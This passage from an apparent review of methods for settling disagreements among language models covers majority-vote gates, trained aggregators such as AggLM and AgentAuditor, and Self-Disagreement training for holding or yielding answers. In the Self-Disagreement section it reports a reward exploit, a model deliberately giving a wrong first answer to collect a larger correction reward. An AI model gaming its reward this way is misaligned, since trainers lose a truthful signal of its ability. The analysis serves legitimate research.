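Always adopting the dissenter's answer sharply reduces accuracy, because the dissenter is right in only a quarter of the splits. The gate recovers 39 of the 175 correct minority answers, or 22.3 percent, and wrongly overrides nine correct majority answers. The net gain of 30 correct answers raises the panel's accuracy from 74.3 to about 76 percent. Even a perfect gate would reach only 84.3 percent, because the models' errors are correlated and the remaining questions have no correct minority answer to adopt.

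This table probably overcounts wrong replacements. He and colleagues count the majority as right in every split where the minority is wrong, although sometimes both sides are wrong and a replacement does no harm. On GSM8K, the majority was wrong on 40 of 137 questions, and the dissenter was right on 16 of those. If the majority had been right on all the other splits, the remaining 24 errors would have to fall on the 61 questions outside the splits, an error rate of 39 percent on school mathematics. Based on the per-benchmark figures, the true loss from always replacing the majority answer could be anywhere from 5.4 to 19.2 points. The same overcount could make the gate's reported net gain and flip precision too low, but not too high.

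### Where the gain came from

| Benchmark | Splits | Correct minorities | AUROC | Threshold | Right / wrong replacements | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 0.823 | 0.85 | 5 / 0 | +5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 0.612 | 0.88 | 3 / 2 | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 0.957 | 0.60 | 11 / 0 | +8.0 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 236 | 49 | 0.746 | 0.76 | 16 / 7 | +1.2 |
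| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 0.681 | 0.87 | 3 / 0 | +1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 21 | 0.581 | 0.94 | 1 / 0 | +0.3 |

GSM8K and ARC-Challenge contain 13 percent of the questions but account for 16 of the 30 additional right answers. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the gate ranked the splits barely better than chance and made one replacement. He and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by arguing that a good dissent is easier to recognise in mathematics, where the dissenter may point out an arithmetic error or supply a missing step. This explanation is plausible and matches the coat example.

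But the GSM8K figures are odd in another way. The panel split on 55 percent of the questions, and its majority was right on only 70.8 percent, less than PaLM-540B achieved by voting in 2022. Either these questions were unusually hard, or the program that compared the answers sometimes treated two forms of the same number as different. If the program did this, some of the "correct minorities" would be artefacts of formatting, and the gate's best result would be weak evidence about reasoning.

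The behaviour features matter most. Without them, the number of additional right answers falls from 30 to 20. Without GPT-4o's assessments it falls to 25, and without the vote features it rises to 31. The three features that the trees used most often are the number of endorsements for the dissenter's reasoning, the number for the majority's, and the difference between the two. The two-vote majority is less likely to be right when the dissenter's reasoning attracts nearly as much agreement as its own. Ranking features by how often the trees used them favours counts over GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgements, because a tree can split many times on a count but only once on a yes-or-no feature.

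In six of the nine wrong replacements, the dissenter was plainly wrong but behaved just like a correct one. In the other three, the question was ambiguous and the answer key was based on the majority's reading, so the gate's score may overstate its mistakes.

### Thresholds tuned on the predictions they are scored on

He and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation in Minority Sentinel, so they scored the trees only on questions the trees were not trained on. But they chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report results. For each benchmark, they tried 91 thresholds on the finished predictions and reported the highest net gain among those that overturned at most 5 percent of right majority answers.

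A search of this kind can hardly show a loss, because it can pick a threshold so high that the gate replaces almost nothing. It can also show a gain by chance. If the gate gave the 33 ARC-Challenge splits random scores, the split with the highest score would be a correct minority with probability 14/33, or 42 percent, in which case a threshold just below that score would give one right replacement and no wrong ones. Such luck is very unlikely on all six benchmarks at once, and the AUROC over all the splits, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.741. So the gate has learned something, but the size of the gain is in doubt. Retraining the gate with 20 different random seeds also gave a gain every time, but that isn't separate evidence if the thresholds were chosen in the same way in each run.

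With one threshold for all benchmarks, the best net gain was 1.08 points, or 19 additional right answers instead of 30. He and colleagues interpret the difference as the benefit of adapting the threshold to each benchmark. Overfitting could equally explain it, a risk they acknowledge for the smaller benchmarks. The single threshold was also chosen on the same predictions used to score it, but one number chosen on 1,754 questions is much less prone to overfitting, so 1.08 points is the better estimate. Choosing the threshold within the four training parts of each round and then applying it once to the fifth would remove the problem.

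The thresholds also show that the gate's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Replacing the majority's answer with the dissenter's improves accuracy on average whenever the dissenter is more likely to be right. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so if the gate's estimates were accurate, replacements should help on average whenever it gives the dissenter a probability above 0.5. The gate improved accuracy only at thresholds of 0.61 and higher, so it overestimated the dissenters' chances of being right. A higher threshold compensates for this in a gate, but using these probabilities as rewards would be hazardous, as a later section explains.

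### Why the judge made things worse

He and colleagues attribute the judge's net loss to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the panel, but their results suggest that the decision rule contributed at least as much. The judge replaced the majority answer whenever it preferred the dissenter's, even slightly, whereas the gate used a tuned threshold. Without a high threshold, the gate produced no gain either.

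The judge's preferences were informative. When it sided with the dissenter, the dissenter was right 42.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent across all splits. He and colleagues also built a gate from GPT-4o's assessments. A threshold on the difference between its two reasoning scores produced seven right replacements and three wrong ones, and using all eight assessments together produced 17 right and seven wrong. These thresholds had the same unfair advantage as before, but GPT-4o gained up to ten answers when only its clearest assessments counted, after losing 24 as a judge.

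Other work also suggests that language models can judge splits. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) combines a judge's ranking of eight candidate answers with how often each answer occurs. This method selected right answers that were outnumbered and clearly beat majority voting on the same candidates. Using the judge's first choice alone was riskier. Where the majority was right, voting did better than the judge's first choice on 17.6 percent of the questions and worse on 8.7 percent.

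In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a model that examines the points where lines of reasoning diverge recovered 65.35 percent of correct minority answers on GSM8K and kept 97.28 percent of correct majority answers. These two rates can be used to work out the result for a different mix of questions. The auditor loses an average of 0.0272 answers per correct majority and gains 0.6535 per correct minority, so it improves on majority vote unless correct majorities outnumber correct minorities by more than 24 to one. On AMC, a harder mathematics test, it recovered 81.82 percent of correct minorities and kept 91.67 percent of correct majorities, which puts the limit at about ten to one. An auditor that helps a weaker panel could therefore lower the accuracy of a stronger panel that has few correct minorities.

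Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) encountered this problem in *ARBITER*, which used repeated runs of a single model. Most direct corrections, including having the model review its own solutions or ranking those solutions by the model's internal states, made a strong majority vote less accurate. They improved on the vote by keeping the majority answer as the default and replacing it only when further attempts by the same model favoured the runner-up strongly enough to outweigh the original votes. In one setting, this recovered about 22 percent of the possible gain.

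### How the two systems compare

DISCOUQ and Minority Sentinel seem about equally good on close splits, although they predict different things and were tested on different models and questions. Minority Sentinel's AUROC was 0.741, and DISCOUQ's was 0.711 on the closest splits. DISCOUQ's average of 0.802 is higher, but it includes unanimous questions, which are easy to tell from close splits.

They also can't replace each other directly. Among the MMLU questions with the closest votes, the majority was right on only 17.9 percent of those in DISCOUQ's least confident group. In a panel of three, that would be a strong reason to look at the dissenter's answer. But five models can give several outvoted answers to a multiple-choice question, and DISCOUQ doesn't estimate which of them is right, or whether any is. DISCOUQ could serve as a gate on yes-or-no questions without changes, though Jiang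 did not try this.

Minority Sentinel's best features are available only after a debate, which takes nine responses per question instead of three and removes many splits before the gate is applied. DISCOUQ uses blind answers, so it keeps every split but depends on a model's assessment of the arguments. Since GPT-4o's assessment accounted for only a small part of Minority Sentinel's gain, debate behaviour may well be the more informative source of features. Settling this would require comparing both feature sets on the same questions, with the blind vote as the baseline.

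Neither system records which model dissented. GPT-4o-mini was the dissenter in six of Minority Sentinel's nine wrong replacements, so a feature for the dissenter's identity, or for its record on similar questions as in META-DES, might have prevented some of them. Such a feature takes no extra work to collect, but it has to be estimated again whenever the panel changes.

### How to test a gate

A gate should be tested on questions and models that weren't used to train it. The five parts used by He and colleagues mix all six benchmarks, so their gate always trained on questions like those in the test. A stricter test trains the gate and sets its threshold on five benchmarks, scores it once on the sixth, and repeats this with each benchmark held out in turn. Jiang's transfer experiment tests a confidence score this way.

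The panel needs a similar test, particularly if the gate uses debate behaviour. Shu's judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts, and a change is far more informative when it comes from a judge that rarely switches. A gate trained on one kind of judge could therefore misinterpret changes by the other. One could test this by freezing the gate, replacing a panel member with a model from a different company, and running the new panel on new questions.

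The gain should also be measured against the best single model, a baseline missing from He and colleagues' comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o-mini and might have been more accurate alone than the whole panel. Ma and Zhang (2026) show how much this baseline can matter in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* They took the majority answer from 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions and replaced it when at least five of eight further responses agreed on a different answer. With a small DeepSeek model supplying the 16 responses and Qwen3-30B the other eight, this raised accuracy from 69.6 to 83.6 percent. But a plain vote over Qwen's eight responses was right 84.0 percent of the time, so including the small model's responses did not improve accuracy.

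Vote margin alone is the other necessary baseline. In a panel of three, every split has the same margin, so the baseline is to keep the majority answer. In a larger panel, it is the same kind of classifier trained with vote share as its only input, as in Jiang's ablation. After a debate, the comparison should also include the blind vote taken beforehand, because a gate that only corrects errors the debate introduced doesn't justify running either one.

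Gates with similar accuracy can differ in how many errors they introduce, so Ma and Zhang separately count replacements that correct an error, introduce one, or exchange one wrong answer for another. When the eight further answers came from programs the model had written, requiring five matching answers corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and introduced none. The net gains, 2.15 and 2.59 points, are close, but a user who must avoid losing right answers would clearly prefer requiring six.

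Stricter rules, however, soon leave too few cases to evaluate them. When a more accurate model supplied the eight responses, 84 percent of replacements corrected an error if seven responses had to match, and 54 percent did if all eight had to. The apparent decline is based on replacements in only five distinct questions, so it doesn't show that unanimity is less reliable.

Every result should therefore be reported with the number of replacements and a confidence interval. Minority Sentinel's flip precision of 81.2 percent is based on 48 replacements, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 90 percent. The interval for its net gain is about 0.9 to 2.5 points. Both intervals are calculated as if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, so the true uncertainty is larger.

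Several runs on one question are not independent evidence. Ma and Zhang account for this with a bootstrap. They redraw the set of questions at random from the original ones thousands of times, keeping all the results for each question together, and measure how much the outcome varies. In one of their additional tests, all 13 replacements corrected an error, but with four runs per question, these may come from fewer than 13 questions. A bootstrap fails when there are no observed errors, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. An exact calculation avoids this problem. On GSM8K, all 11 of the gate's replacements were right, but by this calculation the true rate of wrong replacements could still be as high as 24 percent.

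The fewer answers a gate replaces, the more questions are also needed to test it. If a gate's true flip precision is 65 percent, a test needs about 85 replacements that change whether the result is right to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the gate is better than the break-even point of 50 percent. Minority Sentinel made 48 replacements in 1,754 questions. At that rate, the test would take about 3,100 questions, none of them used for training or for choosing the threshold.

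## Training a model to settle conflicting answers

A gate uses only a few numbers about each split, whereas a language model can read the conflicting solutions. Training can reward the model when its final answer matches the key. Whoever trains it has to choose which questions to use, because panels agree on many questions and most majorities are right. Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same choice years earlier.

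### Learning only where two networks disagree

*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) proposed a rule for training on data in which some labels are wrong. Two networks of the same design start from different random weights. Both predict the class of every example in a batch, then learn only from the examples on which their predictions differ.

Ordinary training changes a network mainly where its prediction contradicts the label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples in a two-class task have wrong labels, and a network is right on 95 percent of all examples. It contradicts the label on 95 of the wrongly labelled examples and 45 of the correctly labelled ones, so about two thirds of the corrections teach it a mistake. That share grows as the network improves. Disagreement between two networks doesn't depend on the label. If the wrong labels are random,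 they make up about 10 percent of the examples on which the networks disagree.

The researchers tested the rule on photos of faces, with gender labels inferred from people's names. At the end of training, their two networks classified 92.2 and 91.9 percent of test photos correctly (averaged over men and women), compared with 88.9 percent for ordinary training. At each method's best point in training, accuracy was 93.6 percent with the rule and 92.2 percent without it, so the rule helped mainly by limiting the loss of accuracy late in training.

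When the networks share an error, they agree, so the rule never trains them to correct it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct a case in which every label is right, but two randomly initialised networks start out wrong together on about a quarter of the inputs and stay wrong forever. In the face experiment, they therefore trained both networks normally for the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps. They also gave less weight to batches in which the networks disagreed on fewer than 10 percent of the examples. Language models would have the same problem. Kohli's nine models were unanimous and wrong on about 29 of 1,000 questions, and the rule would never train on those questions.

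Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, object that training only on examples where two networks disagree can't handle noisy labels by itself, since some of those examples are still mislabelled. They combined this rule with Co-teaching, in which each network picks the examples whose labels best fit its predictions and passes them to the other network to learn from. These examples tend to have correct labels because networks learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions. With Co-teaching alone, however, the two networks become more similar over time and then make the same selection errors. The combined method, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the networks agree, then applies Co-teaching to the rest.

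The table gives test accuracy in percent on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, after the researchers corrupted some of the training labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Disagreement rule | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 35.6 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| 50%, random | 19.6 | 22.6 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| 45%, systematic | 26.1 | 26.1 | 27.4 | 26.5 |

Disagreement alone helped little here, and adding it to Co-teaching helped only when the wrong labels were random. Using both filters also leaves less training data than using one. On this dataset, Yu and colleagues introduced the disagreement filter only halfway through training, and they dropped the other filter when a batch had too few examples left.

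### AggLM: learning to combine eight solutions

These methods use disagreement to choose examples, but neither network reads the other's answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, AggLM, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and instructions to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. Unlike a gate, AggLM can therefore give an answer that no panel member gave.

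The researchers built the training data in four steps:

1. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved each of about 40,000 problems 128 times, with the sampling set for high variety.
2. They divided the 128 solutions into 16 sets of eight.
3. They called a set easy if its most frequent answer was right and hard if it was wrong. Hard sets include those with no right answer at all.
4. They kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones.

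A second copy of Qwen3-1.7B then learned from these sets through group-relative scoring, with eight attempts per set. Each attempt scored 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise, whether that answer was the majority answer, a minority answer or a new one.

The mix of easy and hard sets made a large difference. The table averages accuracy over the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT.

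| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all easy sets) | 43.0% |

Training on hard sets alone achieved almost nothing, and on HMMT 2024 it lowered accuracy from 29.5 to 27.8 percent. The most frequent answer is always wrong in hard sets, so a model trained only on them can learn to reject it without reading the arguments. This seems a more likely explanation than the sparse rewards on hard sets that Zhao and colleagues point out. Adding five easy sets per hundred hard ones was enough for most of the gain, yet it hardly changes how often the model earns a reward. Keeping all the easy sets encourages the opposite shortcut of copying the majority, which then earns the reward on about 73 percent of the sets.

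(The exact mix is uncertain. Sixteen sets for each of 40,000 problems, with 2.7 easy sets for every hard one, would give about 260,000 training examples at the chosen ratio, but Zhao and colleagues report 446,220.)

Hard sets also contain a disproportionate share of the answer key's errors, as "minority right" labels do. The older disagreement rule avoids this weakness.

In the main results, AggLM beat majority voting on all four tests, whichever model had written the solutions. The table gives averages in percent. The reward model, AceMath-72B, scores each solution, and the system selects the answer with the highest score.

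| Who wrote the eight solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Reward model | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning | 7.9 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning | 33.0 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning | 57.8 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |

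In the middle row, which matches the training conditions, AggLM closed a third of the gap between majority voting and a selector that always finds a right answer if there is one. The same model without training did slightly worse than majority voting. The reward model also did worse, although it is about 40 times as large as AggLM.

AggLM kept its advantage on a stronger model's solutions, but mainly on HMMT, where it led by 8.4 points in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. Its lead was at most 1.0 point on either edition of AIME. With weak solutions, most of the gain over voting came from the prompt, not the training.

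Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 sets per problem and four outputs per set, which reduces sampling noise but can't make up for the small number of problems. It is still reassuring that AggLM gained most over voting when the leading answer had few votes, and roughly matched voting when the majority was large.

AggLM generates 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, about a third as many as Qwen3-1.7B needs for one solution. On AIME 2024, eight solutions take about 82,000 tokens and AggLM adds 3,000. Eight more solutions would add another 82,000, and on three of the four tests a vote among 16 solutions was still less accurate than AggLM with eight. (These counts leave out the computation needed to read the solutions.)

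A separate aggregator may not be necessary. The researchers trained one model both to solve problems and to aggregate solutions, and it averaged 45.7 percent as an aggregator. They also mention that Qi and colleagues trained a similar system at about the same time and saw only modest gains.

### AgentAuditor: comparing solutions where they diverge

AggLM reads each solution as a whole. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes AgentAuditor, a system that compares only the passages where solutions differ. A program splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the question, the last shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch and continues to the next fork. In the coat example, the auditor would compare "the two changes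 cancel" with "1.2 times 0.8 is 0.96".

To train the auditor, the researchers collected forks at which one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse output. Let $x$ be the text the auditor reads at a fork, $y_w$ the choice of the right branch and $y_l$ the choice of the wrong one. The loss is

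$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong branch to the right one, relative to where it started.

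The researchers call this "anti-consensus" training, but they also included forks where the majority was right. They balanced the data so that neither a branch's support nor its position would reveal the right choice. AggLM's ablation suggests that this was wise.

The previous section gave AgentAuditor's accuracy for right majorities and right minorities. The table compares it with that of other methods, in percent.

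| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading full solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

AgentAuditor kept correct majority answers and recovered correct minority answers more often than the judge on both tests. The 3.6 percent for solving again on AMC may be a misprint for 36.4 percent, which would be four out of 11. The other two rates in that column correspond to eight and nine out of 11. If the column is based on 11 questions, it is weak evidence either way.

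This comparison can't separate the benefit of training from that of the tree. A second experiment can, because it includes an untrained auditor. Three models answered questions from TriviaQA and from MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. On each dataset, the majority was wrong and another model right on 287 questions. The reported rates imply the following approximate counts of wrong majority answers corrected and right ones lost:

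| Method | MuSiQue, corrected / lost | TriviaQA, corrected / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading full solutions | 147 / 131 | 152 / 192 |
| Untrained auditor | 124 / 63 | 105 / 73 |
| Trained auditor | 186 / 80 | 137 / 32 |

Training raised the auditor's flip precision from 66 to 70 percent on MuSiQue and from 59 to 81 percent on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the judge corrected more errors than the trained auditor but changed six times as many right answers to wrong ones. Majority voting was 29.8 percent accurate on MuSiQue and 59.9 percent on TriviaQA, and the trained auditor raised these figures to 34.2 and 63.4 percent.

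Better selection can't raise accuracy much further on these datasets, because when the majority was wrong, none of the three models had the right answer 83 percent of the time on MuSiQue and 76 percent on TriviaQA. Selection also helps less when the panel is strong. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority was already right on more than 92 percent of the questions.

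### PoTRE: the same task without training

Strong models can pick out some correct answers that were outvoted, without being trained for the task. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) had one model answer each question of Humanity's Last Exam through four procedures: direct reasoning, a debate with a critic, a planning team, and a search over eight candidate answers. The same model then read the four answers with their reasoning and selected one. The table covers questions on which one procedure was right and a wrong answer had more votes.

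| Model | Outvoted right answers | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 206 | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 22.0% |

A majority vote would recover none of these, but picking one of the four answers at random would recover 25 percent. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than that, and DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly worse. The prompt also affected Gemini 3 Flash, which recovered 33.5 percent when told to reason step by step and 25.3 percent when told only to pick the best answer.

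Kankariya and Arık report a "net accuracy gain" of 2.1 to 2.4 points for these models, but they divide the number of recovered answers by the total number of questions without subtracting the correct majority answers that the model overturned. The net gain over voting is therefore unknown. Some recovered answers may also be marked correct only because the answer key is wrong, since Zhai and colleagues found many faulty questions in this exam.

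PoTRE's rates are lower than AgentAuditor's, but PoTRE's questions are far harder, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of training. Comparisons between the trained and untrained versions of AggLM and of AgentAuditor are better evidence, because both versions of each system are given the same solutions.

### Does the model weigh the answers or solve the problem again?

A trained aggregator could do well without learning anything about disagreement. It might solve the problem itself, then either ignore the solutions it was given or pick one that matches its own answer.

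The gain from training a model as an aggregator doesn't come simply from more practice in mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly, its average accuracy rose only from 33.0 to 34.5 percent, while training it as an aggregator raised accuracy from 41.5 to 46.5 percent. A closer comparison would use a majority vote among eight solutions from the newly trained solver.

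AggLM's scores with different solutions are stronger evidence that it relies on them, since a model that ignored the solutions would score the same each time. On AIME 2024, it scored 30.0 percent with weak solutions, 70.7 percent with solutions from its own base model and 82.4 percent with solutions from Qwen3-8B. The base model scored 50.9 percent when it solved each problem once with extended reasoning, so AggLM did worse with weak solutions than it would have with a fresh attempt.

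However, AggLM reworks some problems itself. In one published example, none of the eight solutions had the right answer, 510, and AggLM found it by recalculating an area. It is unclear how often this happens.

AgentAuditor can only select an existing answer, and it was never right on the 2,327 MuSiQue and TriviaQA questions for which no model had the right answer. It could still solve the problem itself and choose the branch that matches its answer, which the system allows as one way to make the final decision when several branches remain. Two results are evidence against this explanation. The auditor writes only about 105 tokens per question, compared with 487 for the model that solves the problem again. That model also recovered far fewer correct minority answers on GSM8K, though it had no training for the task.

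A model could also take a shortcut by following the vote. When AgentAuditor shuffled the order of the branches, accuracy changed by less than one point, although 11.9 percent of the decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1 percent on TriviaQA changed. But the auditor is also given the number of models that support each branch, which shuffling doesn't change, so this test can't rule out reliance on the vote. In PoTRE, when Gemini 3 Flash's four answers all differed and there was no vote to follow, one of them was right on 20.7 percent of the questions. The model selected the right answer on only 5.8 percent of the questions, compared with 5.2 percent expected from random choice.

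Changing the input in specific ways would distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows what each predicts for questions that only a minority answers correctly.

| Change to the input | Solves the problem again | Follows the vote | Weighs the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all solutions | Accuracy stays the same | No vote to follow | Accuracy falls |
| Keep the answers and vote counts, remove the reasoning | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
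| Swap the reasoning between right and wrong answers | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
| Add copies of a wrong solution | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |

A real model probably does some of each, so the size of each change matters more than whether it occurs. The model should also have the same token limit in every condition, since a longer limit makes it easier to solve the problem from scratch.

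AggLM's data allow another test without generating new solutions. Each problem has 16 sets of solutions, and for some problems, certain sets contain one right solution while others contain none. AggLM's success rate on the sets with no right solution estimates how often it solves the problem itself. The increase in that rate when one solution is right measures how much a correct minority solution helps, and comparing sets from the same problem holds difficulty constant.

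## Training a model to hold or give up its answer when challenged

AggLM and AgentAuditor judge solutions without having given an answer of their own. A model in a debate has already answered, so when another model disagrees, it has to keep its answer or give it up. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't show whether the model kept its answer or whether the disagreement helped. Researchers have tried several rewards that also depend on what came before the final answer.

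### Rewards for winning or for changing a mind

Two earlier AI safety proposals reward models for their arguments. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. In market making, one model predicts what a person will answer after reading a series of arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes the arguments and gets more reward the further each one shifts the prediction. The person then reads all the arguments and answers, and developers train the predictor on that answer. After training, they discard the adversary and use only the predictor.

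Neither reward depends on whether an argument corrected an error. A debater that argues persuasively for a wrong answer gets the full reward. In market making, an argument that moves the prediction from 100 euros to 96 can earn as much as one that moves it from 96 to 100. The hope is that no argument can shift the prediction once it is right. But the adversary would then earn nothing, so the reward encourages it to vary its arguments at random so that the predictor can't predict which ones the person will read.

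With an answer key, a reward can distinguish a change of mind that corrects an error from one that introduces it.

### Self-Disagreement

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng train a model on disagreements with itself. Each exchange has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate conversation, the same model reads the question and the answer, and argues against the answer even if it seems right. It doesn't see the key.
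3. Back in the first conversation, the model reads this challenge and rules on whether the challenge's answer is correct.
4. The model gives a final answer.

Training rewards the two answers and the ruling but not the arguments, so the model can't gain reward by writing weak challenges. Training runs eight exchanges per question and scores each exchange's reward relative to the group. Abbasloo and Cheng used only questions that the untrained model answered correctly in more than 5 and at most 60 percent of 32 attempts, which left 476 of 2,629 questions.

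Let $c_T$, $c_A$ and $c_S$ be 1 if the first answer, the challenge's answer and the final answer match the key, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_v$ be 1 if the ruling on the challenge's answer is correct. The reward is

$$R = \beta c_S + 0.4\,c_v + c_T - 0.5\,\text{surrender} - 0.5\,\text{refusal}.$$

- **Final answer:** A right final answer earns $\beta$ points. Normally $\beta$ is 1, but it is 2 if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer.
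- **Ruling:** A correct ruling earns 0.4 points, whichever way it goes.
- **First answer:** A right first answer earns 1 point.
- **Surrender:** The model loses 0.5 points if its first answer was right and its final answer is wrong.
- **Refusal:** The model loses 0.5 points if its first answer was wrong, the challenge was right, and the final answer is still wrong.
- **Format:** If a program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward becomes −0.75. (The published formula also deducts 0.1 for each such error, but the −0.75 always overrides it.)

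For the coat question, whose right answer is 100 euros, the main cases are:

| First answer | Challenge | Ruling on the challenge | Final answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | incorrect | 100 | 1 + 0.4 + 1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 96 | correct | 96 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 100 | correct | 100 | 1 + 0.4 + 0 | 1.4 |
| 96 | 100 | incorrect | 96 | 0 + 0 + 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
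| 96 | 98 | incorrect | 100 | 2 + 0.4 + 0 | 2.4 |

Because the penalties are equal, a good decision earns 1.9 points more than a bad one, both when the model should hold (first two rows) and when it should yield (next two). Without the penalty for refusing to yield, yielding correctly would earn only 1.4 points more than refusing, and training would favour holding an answer over yielding.

The last row suggests that a model could give a wrong first answer on purpose and then collect the double reward for correcting it. Abbasloo and Cheng report that this exploit has occurred with their code. Under the final reward weights, the model gains nothing by doing this, because it earns at most 2.4 points, the same as for being right throughout. If a right first answer earned only half a point, the exploit would earn 2.4 points and being right throughout would earn 1.9. First answers improved during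 training, so there is no sign that the model used the exploit.

A smaller problem is that the program rules on a challenge by checking only its final answer, so the model gets the same 0.4 points for accepting a right answer even when the argument for it is worthless.

### Base models yield too readily

The test has 327 questions from the same eight datasets as the training questions, but none of the questions overlap. A model answers each question once, and 17 challengers then argue against that answer. Fifteen are outside models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The other two are a frozen copy of the untrained model and the model under test.

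The holding rate is how often the model ends with the right answer when its first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong. The yielding rate is how often it ends with the right answer when its first answer was wrong and the challenger's was right. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column, calculated from the published shares, shows how accurate each model would have been if it had ignored every challenge.

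| Model and training | Holds | Yields | Final accuracy | Accuracy if it never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy only | 50.0 | 83.6 | 63.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1 | 93.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, accuracy only | 21.1 | 92.8 | 51.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 | 58.4 |

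Untrained Gemma accepted nearly every correction, but it also gave up three quarters of its right answers when a challenger was wrong. Qwen was less extreme, but would still have been more accurate if it had ignored all challenges.

Training for accuracy alone used the same questions and rewarded a single answer. It improved first answers, especially Gemma's, but both models then held their answers slightly less often when challenged. During training, Qwen's first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, while the rate at which it gave up correct answers rose from 31.8 to 38.9 percent.

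### How much of the gain is better judgement

Self-Disagreement raised final accuracy by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma, but it also reversed the models' bias, so that both now hold their answers against nearly half of all valid corrections. The new bias helps on the test because holding was the right choice in 41 percent of the trained Qwen's exchanges and yielding in only 13 percent.

Abbasloo and Cheng attribute 11.1 points of Qwen's gain and 14.8 of Gemma's to "skill", meaning better decisions in the same situation, and the rest to better first answers. For Qwen, calling this skill overstates how much its decisions improved, because a model that gave the trained Qwen's first answers and never changed them would score 8.2 points of skill by the same formula. The equivalent score for Gemma is 5.8.

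Another of their experiments separates judgement from bias by giving every model the untrained model's first answers and the same challenges. The mean of the two rates is then a fairer measure, because any model that ignores the content of the challenge scores 50 percent, however often it holds its answer. The AUROC measures how well the model's switching distinguishes right challenges from wrong ones.

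| Model and training | Holds | Yields | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4 | 84.0 | 68.7 | 0.72 |
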